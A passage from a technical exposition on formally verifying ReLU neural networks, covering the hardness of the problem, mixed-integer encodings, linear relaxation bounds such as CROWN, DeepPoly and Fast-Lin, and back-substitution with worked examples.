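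No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues argue that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample is a problem of this kind. The easy half of their argument is that checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network. The hard half is a translation from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or".

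Let each variable be an input x that equals 0 or 1, and represent its negation by 1 − x. For a clause with the three entries q1, q2 and q3, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. With n clauses, the y values sum to n exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. A fast way to find such an input would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

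Inputs in a box can also take values between 0 and 1, and the step that Katz and colleagues use to exclude them does not work as printed. For a small number δ, they require

max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ)

to lie between 0 and δ, which is supposed to force x close to 0 or 1. At x = 0.5 both terms are zero, so the requirement holds there too. A different expression repairs the argument. The quantity x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so requiring it to be zero leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. In the repaired network, the pre-activation 2x − 1 ranges over [−1, 1], and that of a clause with three different variables ranges over [−2, 1]. All of these neurons are undecided, as one would expect of a hard problem.

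Approximating the answer is also hard. According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify any fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Instead of listing the patterns, a verifier can leave the search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided neuron a binary variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and the constraints

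h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds because z ≥ l. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes h ≤ u, which holds because z ≤ u. At z = 0 both values of a are allowed, and both give h = 0. The encoding is therefore exact, with h = max(0, z) in every case. Active neurons need only the equation h = z and inactive ones only h = 0, so neither kind needs a binary variable.

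For the worked network, the task is to minimise h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5 over the square with two binary variables, a1 and a2. Since l = −2 and u = 2 for both undecided neurons, the constraints for i = 1 and 2 are

hᵢ ≥ 0, hᵢ ≥ zᵢ, hᵢ ≤ 2aᵢ, hᵢ ≤ zᵢ + 2(1 − aᵢ).

The solver first lets each aᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the task into an ordinary linear program and gives a lower bound on the margin. It fixes binary variables at 0 or 1 only where that bound is not enough, so it can often skip most of the patterns.

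The constants l and u strongly affect how well this works. In trials with general solvers, Katz and colleagues used a single very large constant M in place of the neuron's bounds. That encoding is also exact when the binary variables are whole numbers, but it barely constrains the neuron when they can be fractions. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a network with 4,804 neurons for handwritten digits, at ε = 0.1. With separate values of l and u for each neuron, the average time per image was 3.5 seconds. When they replaced l and u by −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u, the average rose to 4,598 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the bounds. When they computed the bounds for all valid images instead of the small region around one image, the average was 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation.

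### How many neurons are undecided in practice

Tjeng and colleagues also counted the three kinds of neurons. The table gives their averages per test image, where ε is the radius they verified. They trained some of the networks on PGD attacks and used others already trained to minimise a certified bound on the worst-case loss, computed from either a linear or a semidefinite program.

| Network | Training | ε | Undecided | Active | Inactive | Share undecided | Time per image |
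|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 500 | Semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 298 | 74 | 128 | 60% | 312 s |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 200 | PGD | 0.1 | 55 | 87 | 257 | 14% | 3.7 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | PGD | 0.1 | 546 | 3,383 | 875 | 11% | 136 s |
| Digits, small convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 121 | 1,553 | 3,130 | 2.5% | 3.5 s |
| Digits, large convolutional | Linear bound | 0.1 | 312 | 30,176 | 17,576 | 0.6% | 46 s |
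| Colour photographs, small convolutional | Linear bound | 2/255 | 371 | 4,185 | 1,687 | 5.9% | 22 s |
| Colour photographs, residual | Linear bound | 8/255 | 1,906 | 96,122 | 9,468 | 1.8% | 15 s |

The small convolutional networks have two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons. The large one has four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons each. The residual network, in which some connections skip layers, has nine convolutional layers followed by layers of 4,096 and 1,000 neurons.

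A linear program had already tightened the intervals behind these counts where necessary, so plain IBP would leave at least as many neurons undecided. In the network with one hidden layer, however, the intervals are exact even before tightening. Its 298 undecided neurons therefore do switch between active and inactive within the region, and no bounding method could settle them.

All seven networks had some form of robust training, so the low shares of undecided neurons are weak evidence about ordinary networks. The two small convolutional networks for digits have the same architecture, but the one trained on PGD attacks has more than four times as many undecided neurons and takes almost forty times as long to verify. But the count does not determine the time. The residual network has over six times as many undecided neurons as the network with one hidden layer, yet takes a twentieth of the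 time to verify. One difference is that the bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes on average for the residual network and none for the network with one hidden layer.

The number 2ᵏ is also a poor estimate of the work needed in a typical case. For the network with two hidden layers of 200, k = 55 gives about 3.6·10¹⁶ patterns, but the solver examined only 87 search-tree nodes on average and 103,481 for the hardest image. In six of the seven rows, the median image needed no branching.

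Tjeng and colleagues then varied ε while keeping the network fixed. For the small convolutional network trained with the linear bound at ε = 0.1, the number of undecided neurons rose sharply once ε exceeded 0.102. The two other networks they tested showed no such jump. Networks of the same design trained at ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 had only 116, 151 and 173 undecided neurons at those values, so training can largely offset the effect of a larger ε. Training at a larger ε also reduced accuracy, with the error on unaltered test images rising from 1.9% at ε = 0.1 to 26% at ε = 0.4.

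Much smaller networks can have a far higher share of undecided neurons when the region is large. Tsay trained networks to imitate mathematical functions of two variables, and computed IBP bounds over the functions' whole domain instead of a small neighbourhood of one input. In networks with three hidden layers of 25 neurons, all 75 neurons were undecided. Penalizing the width of the intervals during training reduced the number to between 32 and 43. Without the penalty, the solver consistently failed to finish within its 30-minute limit on networks with five hidden layers, or 125 neurons. The task was also harder than certification, because Tsay wanted the exact minimum of the output, whereas a verifier can stop once it has a positive lower bound on the margin.

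Tsay also tried penalizing the gap between a network's true output and the bound from the linear program. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap at the training points but did not reduce the number of undecided neurons. A neuron with the interval [1, 1000] is active, while one with [−0.01, 0.01] is undecided, even though approximating the ReLU on that narrow interval introduces an error of at most 0.01.

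## Choosing the two lines for an undecided neuron

Linear relaxation encloses an undecided neuron's output h between two straight lines. The upper line lies on or above the ReLU's graph for every z from l to u, and the lower line lies on or below it. One upper line is better than all others, but the best lower line depends on how the rest of the network uses h.

### The upper line

The straight line through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), has slope u/(u − l) and gives the bound

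h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For z ≤ 0 the bound holds because h = 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0. For z ≥ 0 we have h = z, and the line exceeds z by

u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l),

which is never negative, since l < 0 and z ≤ u.

No lower line is valid. Suppose that some straight line g satisfies g(z) ≥ max(0, z) on the interval. Then g(l) ≥ 0 and g(u) ≥ u. Every z in the interval is a weighted average (1 − t)l + tu, with t = (z − l)/(u − l), and a straight line preserves weighted averages. Therefore

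g(z) = (1 − t)g(l) + t·g(u) ≥ tu = u(z − l)/(u − l).

So every valid upper line lies on or above this one throughout the interval. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) also permits steeper lines through (l, 0), and IBP's bound h ≤ u is a flat line through (u, u). Both are sound, but each is looser than the best line everywhere except at the point where the two meet.

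The line meets the ReLU's graph at both ends of the interval, and the vertical gap between them is widest at z = 0. There the ReLU outputs 0 and the line has height

u|l|/(u + |l|),

where |l| = −l because l is negative. In the worked network, z1 and z2 both have the interval [−2, 2], so the upper lines are h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, with a largest gap of 1.

This gap is always smaller than both u and |l|. A neuron with the interval [−0.01, 100] therefore has a gap of just under 0.01, even though its interval is about 100 wide. For intervals of a given width w, the gap is largest, at w/4, when the interval is centred on zero.

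### The same line from the exact encoding

The mixed-integer encoding leads to the same upper line. The constraints that involve its binary variable a are h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l·(1 − a). Let a take any value between 0 and 1, as a solver does in its first pass. For a given z, raising a loosens the constraint h ≤ u·a and tightens h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), so h can be largest where the two limits are equal:

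u·a = z − l + l·a, and hence a = (z − l)/(u − l).

Putting this value into h ≤ u·a gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). The other two constraints, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, don't change. Tjeng and colleagues note that relaxing their encoding this way gives the formulation Ehlers had used.

The calculation also explains why their solver did so badly when it used −M and M instead of l and u. The relaxed constraints then give only h ≤ (z + M)/2. For a neuron with the interval [−1, 3] and M = 3, this allows h = 1 at z = −1, where the true output is 0. With M = 1000, it allows h = 500 at z = 0, where the upper line for [−1, 3] allows only 0.75.

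### The lower lines

A ReLU's output satisfies both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Any weighted average of the two right-hand sides is also a lower bound, so

h ≥ (1 − α)·0 + α·z = αz for every α between 0 and 1.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) derive the family this way in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, then check directly that αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive.

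No other lower line is worth using. Any valid lower line cz + d cannot exceed the ReLU at z = 0, so d ≤ 0.

- If c is between 0 and 1, then cz + d ≤ cz, so the line cz from the family is at least as good.
- If c > 1, the line is at most 0 at z = 0 and at most u at z = u, so it stays at or below z between those points. For negative z it is at most cz, which is less than z. The line with α = 1 is therefore at least as good.
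- If c < 0, the line is at most 0 at both z = l and z = 0, and it falls from there on. The line with α = 0 is therefore at least as good.

No lower slope α in the family gives the tightest bound for every z. Raising α lifts the line for positive z and lowers it for negative z. With α = 1, the bound is exact for z ≥ 0, but at z = l it equals l when the true output is 0. With α = 0, it is exact for z ≤ 0 and too low by u at z = u. Roth notes that the best convex lower bound on the ReLU is not a single linear function.

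### The triangle bound

Keeping both extreme lower lines along with the upper line gives three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For an undecided neuron with input x between l and u and output y, the inequalities y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Ehlers used these inequalities in 2017 to build a linear approximation of a whole network that a linear-programming solver could handle.

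The triangle is convex and contains the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. It is the smallest such set because all three of its corners lie on the graph. A convex set contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so any convex set that contains the corners must contain the whole triangle.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) extends this to other activation functions. It proves that the tightest convex region for a single neuron lies between two functions. At each z, the lower function is the greatest value among all linear lower bounds, and the upper function is the least value among all linear upper bounds. For the ReLU, the greatest value of αz over all α in [0, 1] is z when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. The lower lines together therefore recover the ReLU exactly, and a method loses precision only when it has to choose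 one of them. A tighter relaxation than the triangle requires bounds that treat several neurons jointly.

According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Reluplex used a looser region that kept h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z but replaced the sloping upper line with h ≤ u. At z = l, this region allows any output from 0 to u, whereas the triangle allows only 0.

### Why two lines are easier to substitute than three

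A linear-programming solver keeps h as a variable, so the triangle adds only three inequalities per undecided neuron. Back-substitution avoids the solver by replacing h with a formula in z. If h has two lower bounds, there are two possible formulas, and the number of combinations doubles with each such neuron.

The triangle gives each undecided neuron two lower lines. A lower bound on a weighted sum of neurons uses one of these lines for each undecided neuron with a positive weight, so p such neurons give 2ᵖ lower bounds. An upper bound uses one for each undecided neuron with a negative weight, so n such neurons give 2ⁿ upper bounds. Singh and colleagues use this count to explain why their verifier, DeepPoly, keeps only one lower line. In the worked network, h1 and h2 both enter the margin with positive coefficients, so the triangle would give four linear lower bounds on it. With 20 such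 neurons there would be more than a million, and substituting through another layer could multiply them again. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that the number of constraints can grow exponentially with depth.

With one upper and one lower line, each neuron has exactly one replacement wherever it appears, so the bound remains a single linear formula back to the input. The last step is then easy, because finding the minimum of a linear function over a box takes only simple arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues also tried parabolas, but substituting those produces quadratic functions that can have several local minima, so the lowest value is hard to find unless the curvatures are chosen carefully.

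Dropping a lower line enlarges the set of outputs allowed. With α = 1, the two lines allow negative values of h, which a ReLU never produces. DeepPoly then records [l, u] as the interval for h, whereas IBP would record [0, u]. Zero is still a true lower bound on h, but Singh and colleagues require the stored interval to contain everything the two lines allow, and their method relies on this.

### Three rules for the lower slope

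The simplest rule gives both lines the same slope, α = u/(u − l). Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use it in their algorithm Fast-Lin:

uz/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lines are parallel, and the vertical distance between them is u|l|/(u + |l|). Because the slopes are equal, the upper and lower bounds on the network's output differ only in their constants, so the coefficients need to be computed only once.

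Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), arrive at the same two lines from a different starting point. Their verifier DeepZ describes each layer by a zonotope. This is a set in which every neuron has a linear formula in shared variables that range over [−1, 1], much like the formulas that Szász and Bánhelyi compared with intervals. For an undecided neuron, DeepZ writes

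h = λz + μ + μe,

where e is a new variable between −1 and 1. The smallest value this allows is λz and the largest is λz + 2μ, so the lines have to be parallel. That leaves only the slope λ to choose:

- For λ up to u/(u − l), the lowest valid upper line passes through (u, u), and the area between the lines is (1 − λ)u(u − l). This shrinks as λ grows.
- For λ from u/(u − l) up to 1, the lowest valid upper line passes through (l, 0), and the area is λ|l|(u − l). This grows with λ.

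The smallest area is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), the slope Fast-Lin uses, where both formulas give u|l|.

A method that lets the slopes differ can do better. Between the line αz and the upper line, the vertical distance is α|l| at z = l and (1 − α)u at z = u, and it changes linearly in between. The enclosed area is the average of those two distances times the width of the interval:

½(α|l| + (1 − α)u)(u + |l|).

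*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses an equivalent formula to find the best slope. The area is linear in α, so it is smallest at one end of the range, with α = 1 if u > |l| and α = 0 if u < |l|. DeepPoly and CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, use the same rule. Zhang and colleagues measure the area from the lower line to the ReLU instead of to the upper line. This leads to the same choice because the two areas differ by the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line, which does not depend on α.

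Baader and colleagues call CROWN and DeepPoly mathematically identical. For ReLUs this is true except when u = |l|, where CROWN takes α = 1 and DeepPoly takes α = 0. Both undecided neurons of the worked network have the interval [−2, 2], so the exception applies to them. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives an area of 4, so the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

### How the areas compare

The fourth column of the table shows a neuron that is mostly on, with l = −1 and u = 3, and the fifth shows one that is mostly off, with l = −3 and u = 1.

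| Bound | Where it appears | Area | [−1, 3] | [−3, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Ehlers | u\|l\|/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Upper line and h ≥ z (α = 1) | CROWN and DeepPoly if u > \|l\| | \|l\|(u + \|l\|)/2 | 2 | 6 |
| Parallel lines | Fast-Lin and DeepZ | u\|l\| | 3 | 3 |
| Upper line and h ≥ 0 (α = 0) | CROWN and DeepPoly if u < \|l\| | u(u + \|l\|)/2 | 6 | 2 |
| h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u | Reluplex | u(u + 2\|l\|)/2 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
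| Box, 0 ≤ h ≤ u | IBP | u(u + \|l\|) | 12 | 4 |

Swapping u and |l| leaves the areas of the triangle and the parallel lines unchanged but reverses which of α = 0 and α = 1 gives the smaller area. Fixing α at 1 encloses a larger area than IBP's box whenever |l| is more than twice u, as in [−3, 1]. Fixing α at 0 always gives a region that lies inside the box and has half its area.

The adaptive rule is safer than either fixed slope. Dividing the formulas shows that its area is between one and two times that of the triangle, which needs a third line. It never gives a larger area than parallel lines and can reduce the area by up to half, with the largest reductions when one end of the interval is close to zero. For [−0.01, 100], the rule chooses α = 1, which gives an area of about 0.5, compared with 1 for parallel lines and about 5,000 for α = 0. As l rises to zero, the areas for α = 1 and parallel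 lines shrink to zero, matching the exact formula h = z for an active neuron, but the area for α = 0 does not.

Looseness can also be measured by the largest vertical distance between the lines instead of the area between them, and parallel lines minimise this distance. It is the greater of α|l| and (1 − α)u, which is smallest when the two are equal, at the parallel slope α = u/(u + |l|). For the interval [−1, 3], the parallel lines are 0.75 apart everywhere, whereas the lines with α = 1 are 1 apart at z = −1.

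### The argument for the smallest area

If every z in [l, u] is equally likely, the average vertical distance between the lines is the area divided by the width of the interval, and the average height of the lower line αz is α(l + u)/2. This height is greatest at α = 1 if u > |l| and at α = 0 if u < |l|, which is again the adaptive rule.

*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) extends this argument from one neuron to a whole layer. It measures the looseness of a bound on the next layer by averaging the bound over the box of possible pre-activations. The bound is a weighted sum with one term for each neuron, and the weights are constants, so the average splits into separate terms. The layer's bound is therefore tightest on average when each neuron's lines are tightest on average. The weights matter only through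 their signs, which determine whether each neuron contributes its upper or its lower line.

The rule takes very little computation because it only compares u with |l| for each undecided neuron and uses no information about the later layers. Zhang and colleagues also found that it certified larger regions than Fast-Lin's parallel lines did.

### Why the best slope depends on the output

A certificate needs a high minimum, and a line that is higher on average can have a lower minimum once the rest of the network is taken into account. Suppose a neuron has z in [−1, 3] and the network's output is

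f = h − 0.1z,

where an active neuron supplies the second term. The true minimum of f is 0, at z = 0. Replacing h by αz gives the lower bound f ≥ (α − 0.1)z, whose smallest value on the interval depends on the slope.

| Lower slope α | Area between the lines | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (adaptive rule) | 2 | −0.9 |
| 0.75 (parallel lines) | 3 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 6 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 0 |

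The choice with the smallest area gives the worst of the four bounds. Setting α = 0.1 makes the two terms in z cancel and gives the exact bound, even though the area is almost three times the smallest.

With the adaptive rule, a tighter interval can also give a worse bound. If z ranged over [−4, 3] in the same example, u would be smaller than |l|, so the rule would set α = 0 and give f ≥ −0.3. Narrowing the interval to [−1, 3] switches the slope to 1 and lowers the bound to −0.9. The rule causes this loss, because the slope 0 is still valid on the narrower interval and would have kept the bound at −0.3.

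The sign of the neuron's coefficient also determines which line a bound uses. If h enters the output with a negative coefficient, a lower bound on the output uses the upper line, so changing α has no direct effect on that bound. An upper bound on the same output uses αz. LeCates and Wu (2026) observe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that the best slope for one bound may therefore not be the best for the other. Their program stores a separate slope for each.

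Even two networks that compute the same function can need different slopes. The absolute value |x| equals both max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and 2·max(0, x) − x. For x in [−1, 1], setting α = 0 in the first formula gives the exact lower bound of 0. In the second, α = 0 gives the lower bound −x, which can be as low as −1, whereas α = 0.5 gives x − x = 0. Baader and colleagues prove that for every convex function of one input made of finitely many straight pieces, some ReLU network computes the function and has exact output bounds on every interval when all lower slopes are 0. The same is true when all are 1. A fixed slope can therefore be enough for a suitable network, but a verifier usually cannot choose the network.

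The remaining option is to leave α free and optimise it for tighter output bounds, as *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) describes. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so optimising within that range cannot make a certificate unsound.

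## Carrying the lines back to the input

The lines for an undecided neuron bound its output in terms of its own pre-activation, but the claim is about the margin over a region of inputs. To connect the two, back-substitution starts from the margin and replaces neurons with their lines, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain.

### The procedure

Suppose every hidden neuron already has bounds (l, u), for example from IBP. The margin is a linear formula in the last hidden layer's outputs,

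m = Σ aⱼhⱼ + c.

A lower bound on it takes three steps:

1. Replace each hⱼ by a formula in its pre-activation zⱼ. For an active neuron this is zⱼ, and for an inactive one it is 0. For an undecided neuron, use the lower line αⱼzⱼ if aⱼ is positive and the upper line if aⱼ is negative.
2. Replace each zⱼ by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus its bias, and collect the terms.
3. If the formula now contains only inputs, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 with the new coefficients.

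The sign rule keeps the lower bound on the margin valid because no replacement can raise the formula's value. Multiplying h ≥ αz by a positive coefficient preserves the inequality, and multiplying h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) by a negative coefficient reverses it. An upper bound on the margin uses the upper line for positive coefficients and the lower line for negative ones.

In matrix form, let sⱼ and tⱼ be the slope and the constant of the formula that replaces hⱼ, so that the replacement is sⱼzⱼ + tⱼ. One round then turns the coefficients a and the constant c into

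a′ = (a ∘ s)W and c′ = c + Σ aⱼ(sⱼbⱼ + tⱼ),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The signs that determine the lines are those of the collected coefficients. A neuron may influence the margin along many paths, some positive and some negative, and the procedure adds these up before it chooses a line.

### The minimum over the region

The result is a linear function of the input with m(x) ≥ g·x + c for every x in the region. If each input may move by ε from x₀, the smallest value of that function is

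g·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|gᵢ|,

which it reaches when every input with a positive coefficient is as low as possible and every input with a negative coefficient is as high as possible.

Other regions need only a different last term. Let the region contain all x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) and p = ∞ stands for the largest absolute entry. Zhang and colleagues show that the minimum is then

g·x₀ + c − ε‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

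For a box, p = ∞ and q = 1, which gives the sum of absolute values again. For a ball in straight-line distance, p and q are both 2. For p = 1, where the absolute changes add up to at most ε, q is ∞ and only the coefficient with the largest absolute value counts. With g = (3, −4), the amounts subtracted for the three regions are 7ε, 5ε and 4ε, and none of these calculations requires an optimisation solver.

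### The worked network

Replacing the settled neurons h3 and h4 leaves m = h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5, as before. The undecided neurons h1 and h2 have positive coefficients, so their lower lines replace them:

m ≥ α1(x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2) − x1 + 0.5

= (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5.

On the square with ε = 1 around the origin, the lower bound is therefore

0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2|.

| α1 | α2 | Linear lower bound on m | Smallest value on the square |
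|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −x1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −x2 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | x1 + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With slopes of 0 or 1, back-substitution does no better than IBP's merged bound of −0.5. With both slopes at 1/2, it gives the exact minimum of 0.5 and certifies class A. The first four formulas are valid lower bounds, but each falls below zero near a different edge of the square. The margin is at least −x1 + 0.5 and also at least x1 + 0.5, so it is at least their average, which is 0.5 everywhere. Setting both slopes to 1/2 gives this average.

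Fast-Lin's parallel lines have slope 1/2 here, so Fast-Lin certifies the claim. CROWN and DeepPoly don't, because when the interval is symmetric around zero, CROWN sets the lower line's slope to 1 and DeepPoly sets it to 0.

For the upper bound, the upper lines h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1 give

m ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 − x1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

IBP's upper bound is 5.5 and the true maximum is 1.5. The bound of 2.5 uses only upper lines, so no choice of α changes it. At every point of the square, the two upper lines together exceed the true outputs by at least 1. Each line is exact only at the ends of its interval, and no input puts both z1 and z2 at an end.

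### Why x1 cancels

In both calculations, h1 and h2 together contribute x1, and h3 contributes −x1. Back-substitution adds these coefficients before it takes any absolute values, whereas IBP has already reduced the three neurons to separate intervals. For the same reason, back-substitution recovers the true range [992, 1056] in the ten-layer example, where IBP gives [0, 2048].

The cancellation also depends on starting from the margin. If we bound the two scores separately with slopes of 1/2, we get A ≥ 2·x1 + 4.5, which is at least 2.5, and B = 2·x1 + 4, which is at most 6. The resulting lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, which is worse than IBP's −2.5 for separate scores. Subtracting the two formulas before minimising cancels the 2·x1 terms and gives 0.5 again. Zhang and colleagues state their main criterion with separately bounded scores and mention the merged version in a footnote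 as an improvement.

Back-substitution also certifies much larger regions in this example. With inputs in [−ε, ε] and slopes of 1/2, the lower bound stays at 0.5 for every ε up to 2. Beyond that, z3 and z4 also become undecided. Their coefficients are negative, so their upper lines enter the formula and the bound becomes 4.5 − 2ε. The method therefore certifies every radius below 2.25. IBP and back-substitution with slopes of 0 or 1 both certify radii only up to 0.5. Class A actually wins at every radius below 4.5.

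### A network with two hidden layers

With a second hidden layer, the procedure has to choose lines twice. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a small example with x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]. Its first hidden layer has the pre-activations

p1 = 2·x1 + x2 and p2 = −3·x1 + 4·x2,

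with outputs r1 = max(0, p1) and r2 = max(0, p2). The second has

q1 = 4·r1 − 2·r2 and q2 = 2·r1 + r2,

and the network's output is f = −2·max(0, q1) + max(0, q2). IBP gives p1 in [−5, 7], p2 in [−10, 18], q1 in [−36, 28] and q2 in [0, 32], and from these it finds that f lies in [−56, 32]. The exact range is about [−33, 18.9].

To bound f from below, start with the second hidden layer. The neuron with pre-activation q2 is active, so q2 replaces its output. The other neuron is undecided and has the coefficient −2, so its upper line (28/64)(q1 + 36) replaces it:

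f ≥ −0.875·q1 + q2 − 31.5.

Inserting the formulas for q1 and q2 gives

f ≥ −1.5·r1 + 2.75·r2 − 31.5.

The coefficient of r1 combines −3.5 from q1 with +2 from q2. Since the total is negative, the upper line (7/12)(p1 + 5) replaces r1. The coefficient of r2 is positive, so its lower line α·p2 replaces it. With α = 0, the slope that Marzari and colleagues use for simplicity, the result is

f ≥ −0.875·p1 − 35.875 = −1.75·x1 − 0.875·x2 − 35.875.

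Its minimum is −42, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3. The same procedure with the lines reversed gives an upper bound of about 24.3. Back-substitution removes more than half of IBP's excess at each end.

### When plain intervals are tighter

Linear bounds can be looser than IBP bounds. For z in [−1, 3], the lower line with slope 1 gives only h ≥ −1, whereas IBP gives h ≥ 0.

The same loss can affect a whole network. In the example with two hidden layers, p2 ranges over [−10, 18], so the smallest-area rule sets α = 1 for r2. The linear bound then becomes

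f ≥ −10·x1 + 10.125·x2 − 35.875,

with a minimum of −66, which is worse than IBP's −56. At that minimum, where x1 = 2 and x2 = −1, p2 equals −10 and the lower line allows r2 = −10, although the true output is 0.

With α = 0 for every undecided neuron and IBP's own intervals, the lower bound at the input is at least as high as IBP's merged bound. This is because no substitution lowers the smallest value of the current formula over IBP's box for the layer it refers to. Where h has a positive coefficient, replacing it by 0 leaves the smallest value unchanged, since IBP's interval [0, u] also starts at 0. Where the coefficient is negative, h is replaced by the upper line, which never exceeds u, so the smallest value cannot fall. Replacing z by its weighted sum cannot lower it either, because all the sums lie inside IBP's box for z.

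Fixing every slope at 0 would rule out the slopes of 1/2 that solved the worked network, so a verifier usually computes both kinds of bound and keeps the better one. Both are valid, so the larger of two lower bounds and the smaller of two upper bounds are valid too. In the last example, this gives a lower bound of −56 instead of −66. The same comparison works for each hidden neuron's interval and takes almost no extra computation if the verifier has already run IBP to get those intervals.

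### The same calculation as the dual of a linear program

Back-substitution can also be derived from the triangle bound. Using all three of the triangle's inequalities for every undecided neuron turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Such a program can be bounded from below by multiplying each inequality by a nonnegative number and adding the results, with the numbers chosen so that the sum gives a lower bound on the margin. The dual program is the problem of finding the multipliers that give the highest bound, but any permitted multipliers give a valid one.

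Each replacement in back-substitution is a choice of multipliers for the neuron's inequalities. If an undecided neuron has a positive coefficient a, multiplying h ≥ z by αa and h ≥ 0 by (1 − α)a and adding the results gives ah ≥ αaz, which is the replacement by the lower line. The slope α is therefore the fraction of a assigned to h ≥ z. If a is negative, the upper line's inequality gets the full multiplier |a|.

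Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derive the method in this way. They show that the dual program has the form of a network that runs backwards. It starts from the negated margin coefficients −c and computes, layer by layer,

ν̂ = Wᵀν,

where ν holds the values that come from the layer above. The next values of ν depend on the kind of neuron:

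- For an inactive neuron, ν = 0.
- For an active neuron, ν = ν̂.
- For an undecided neuron, ν = ν̂·u/(u − l) if ν̂ is positive and ν = αν̂ if it is negative.

The signs are reversed at the start, so a positive ν̂ corresponds to a negative coefficient in back-substitution, and the two sets of rules match. The only free variables are the slopes α, each between 0 and 1.

Every choice of slopes in that range is permitted in the dual, which confirms that the bound is sound. Since a linear program and its dual have the same best value, the best slopes give the same minimum that a solver would find with the full triangles, as long as both use the same intervals (l, u). One lower line per neuron therefore gives a bound as tight as the triangle does if the slopes are the best ones for the output being bounded. In the worked network, the highest value of 0.5 − |α1 + α2 − 1| − |α1 − α2| is 0.5, so a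 solver would also return 0.5.

Wong and Kolter fix α = u/(u − l) rather than searching for the best slopes. This makes the backward pass linear because the slope no longer depends on the sign. The choice gives Fast-Lin's parallel lines, and Weng and colleagues note that the two approaches lead to the same procedure for bounding each layer. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* places CROWN in the same framework, with the slopes set by CROWN's adaptive rule.

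Like backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, the backward pass multiplies by the transposed weight matrices. At each ReLU, backpropagation uses a factor of 0 or 1, depending on whether the neuron is off or on for the current input. Back-substitution also uses 0 or 1 for decided neurons, but it uses a slope between 0 and 1 for undecided ones. If no neuron is undecided, the coefficients g are the gradient of the margin, and the bound is exact.

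Wong and Kolter also compare their bounds with layer-by-layer boxes on a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. For ε = 0.05, the true range is [1.81, 1.85] for the first output and [−1.33, −1.29] for the second, so the first is larger by at least 3.1. The boxes give [−11.68, 13.47] and [−16.36, 11.48], which guarantee only that the first output minus the second is above about −23. The region from the linear program is close to the true one at this radius, but much looser at larger radii because more neurons are undecided.

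### Forward propagation

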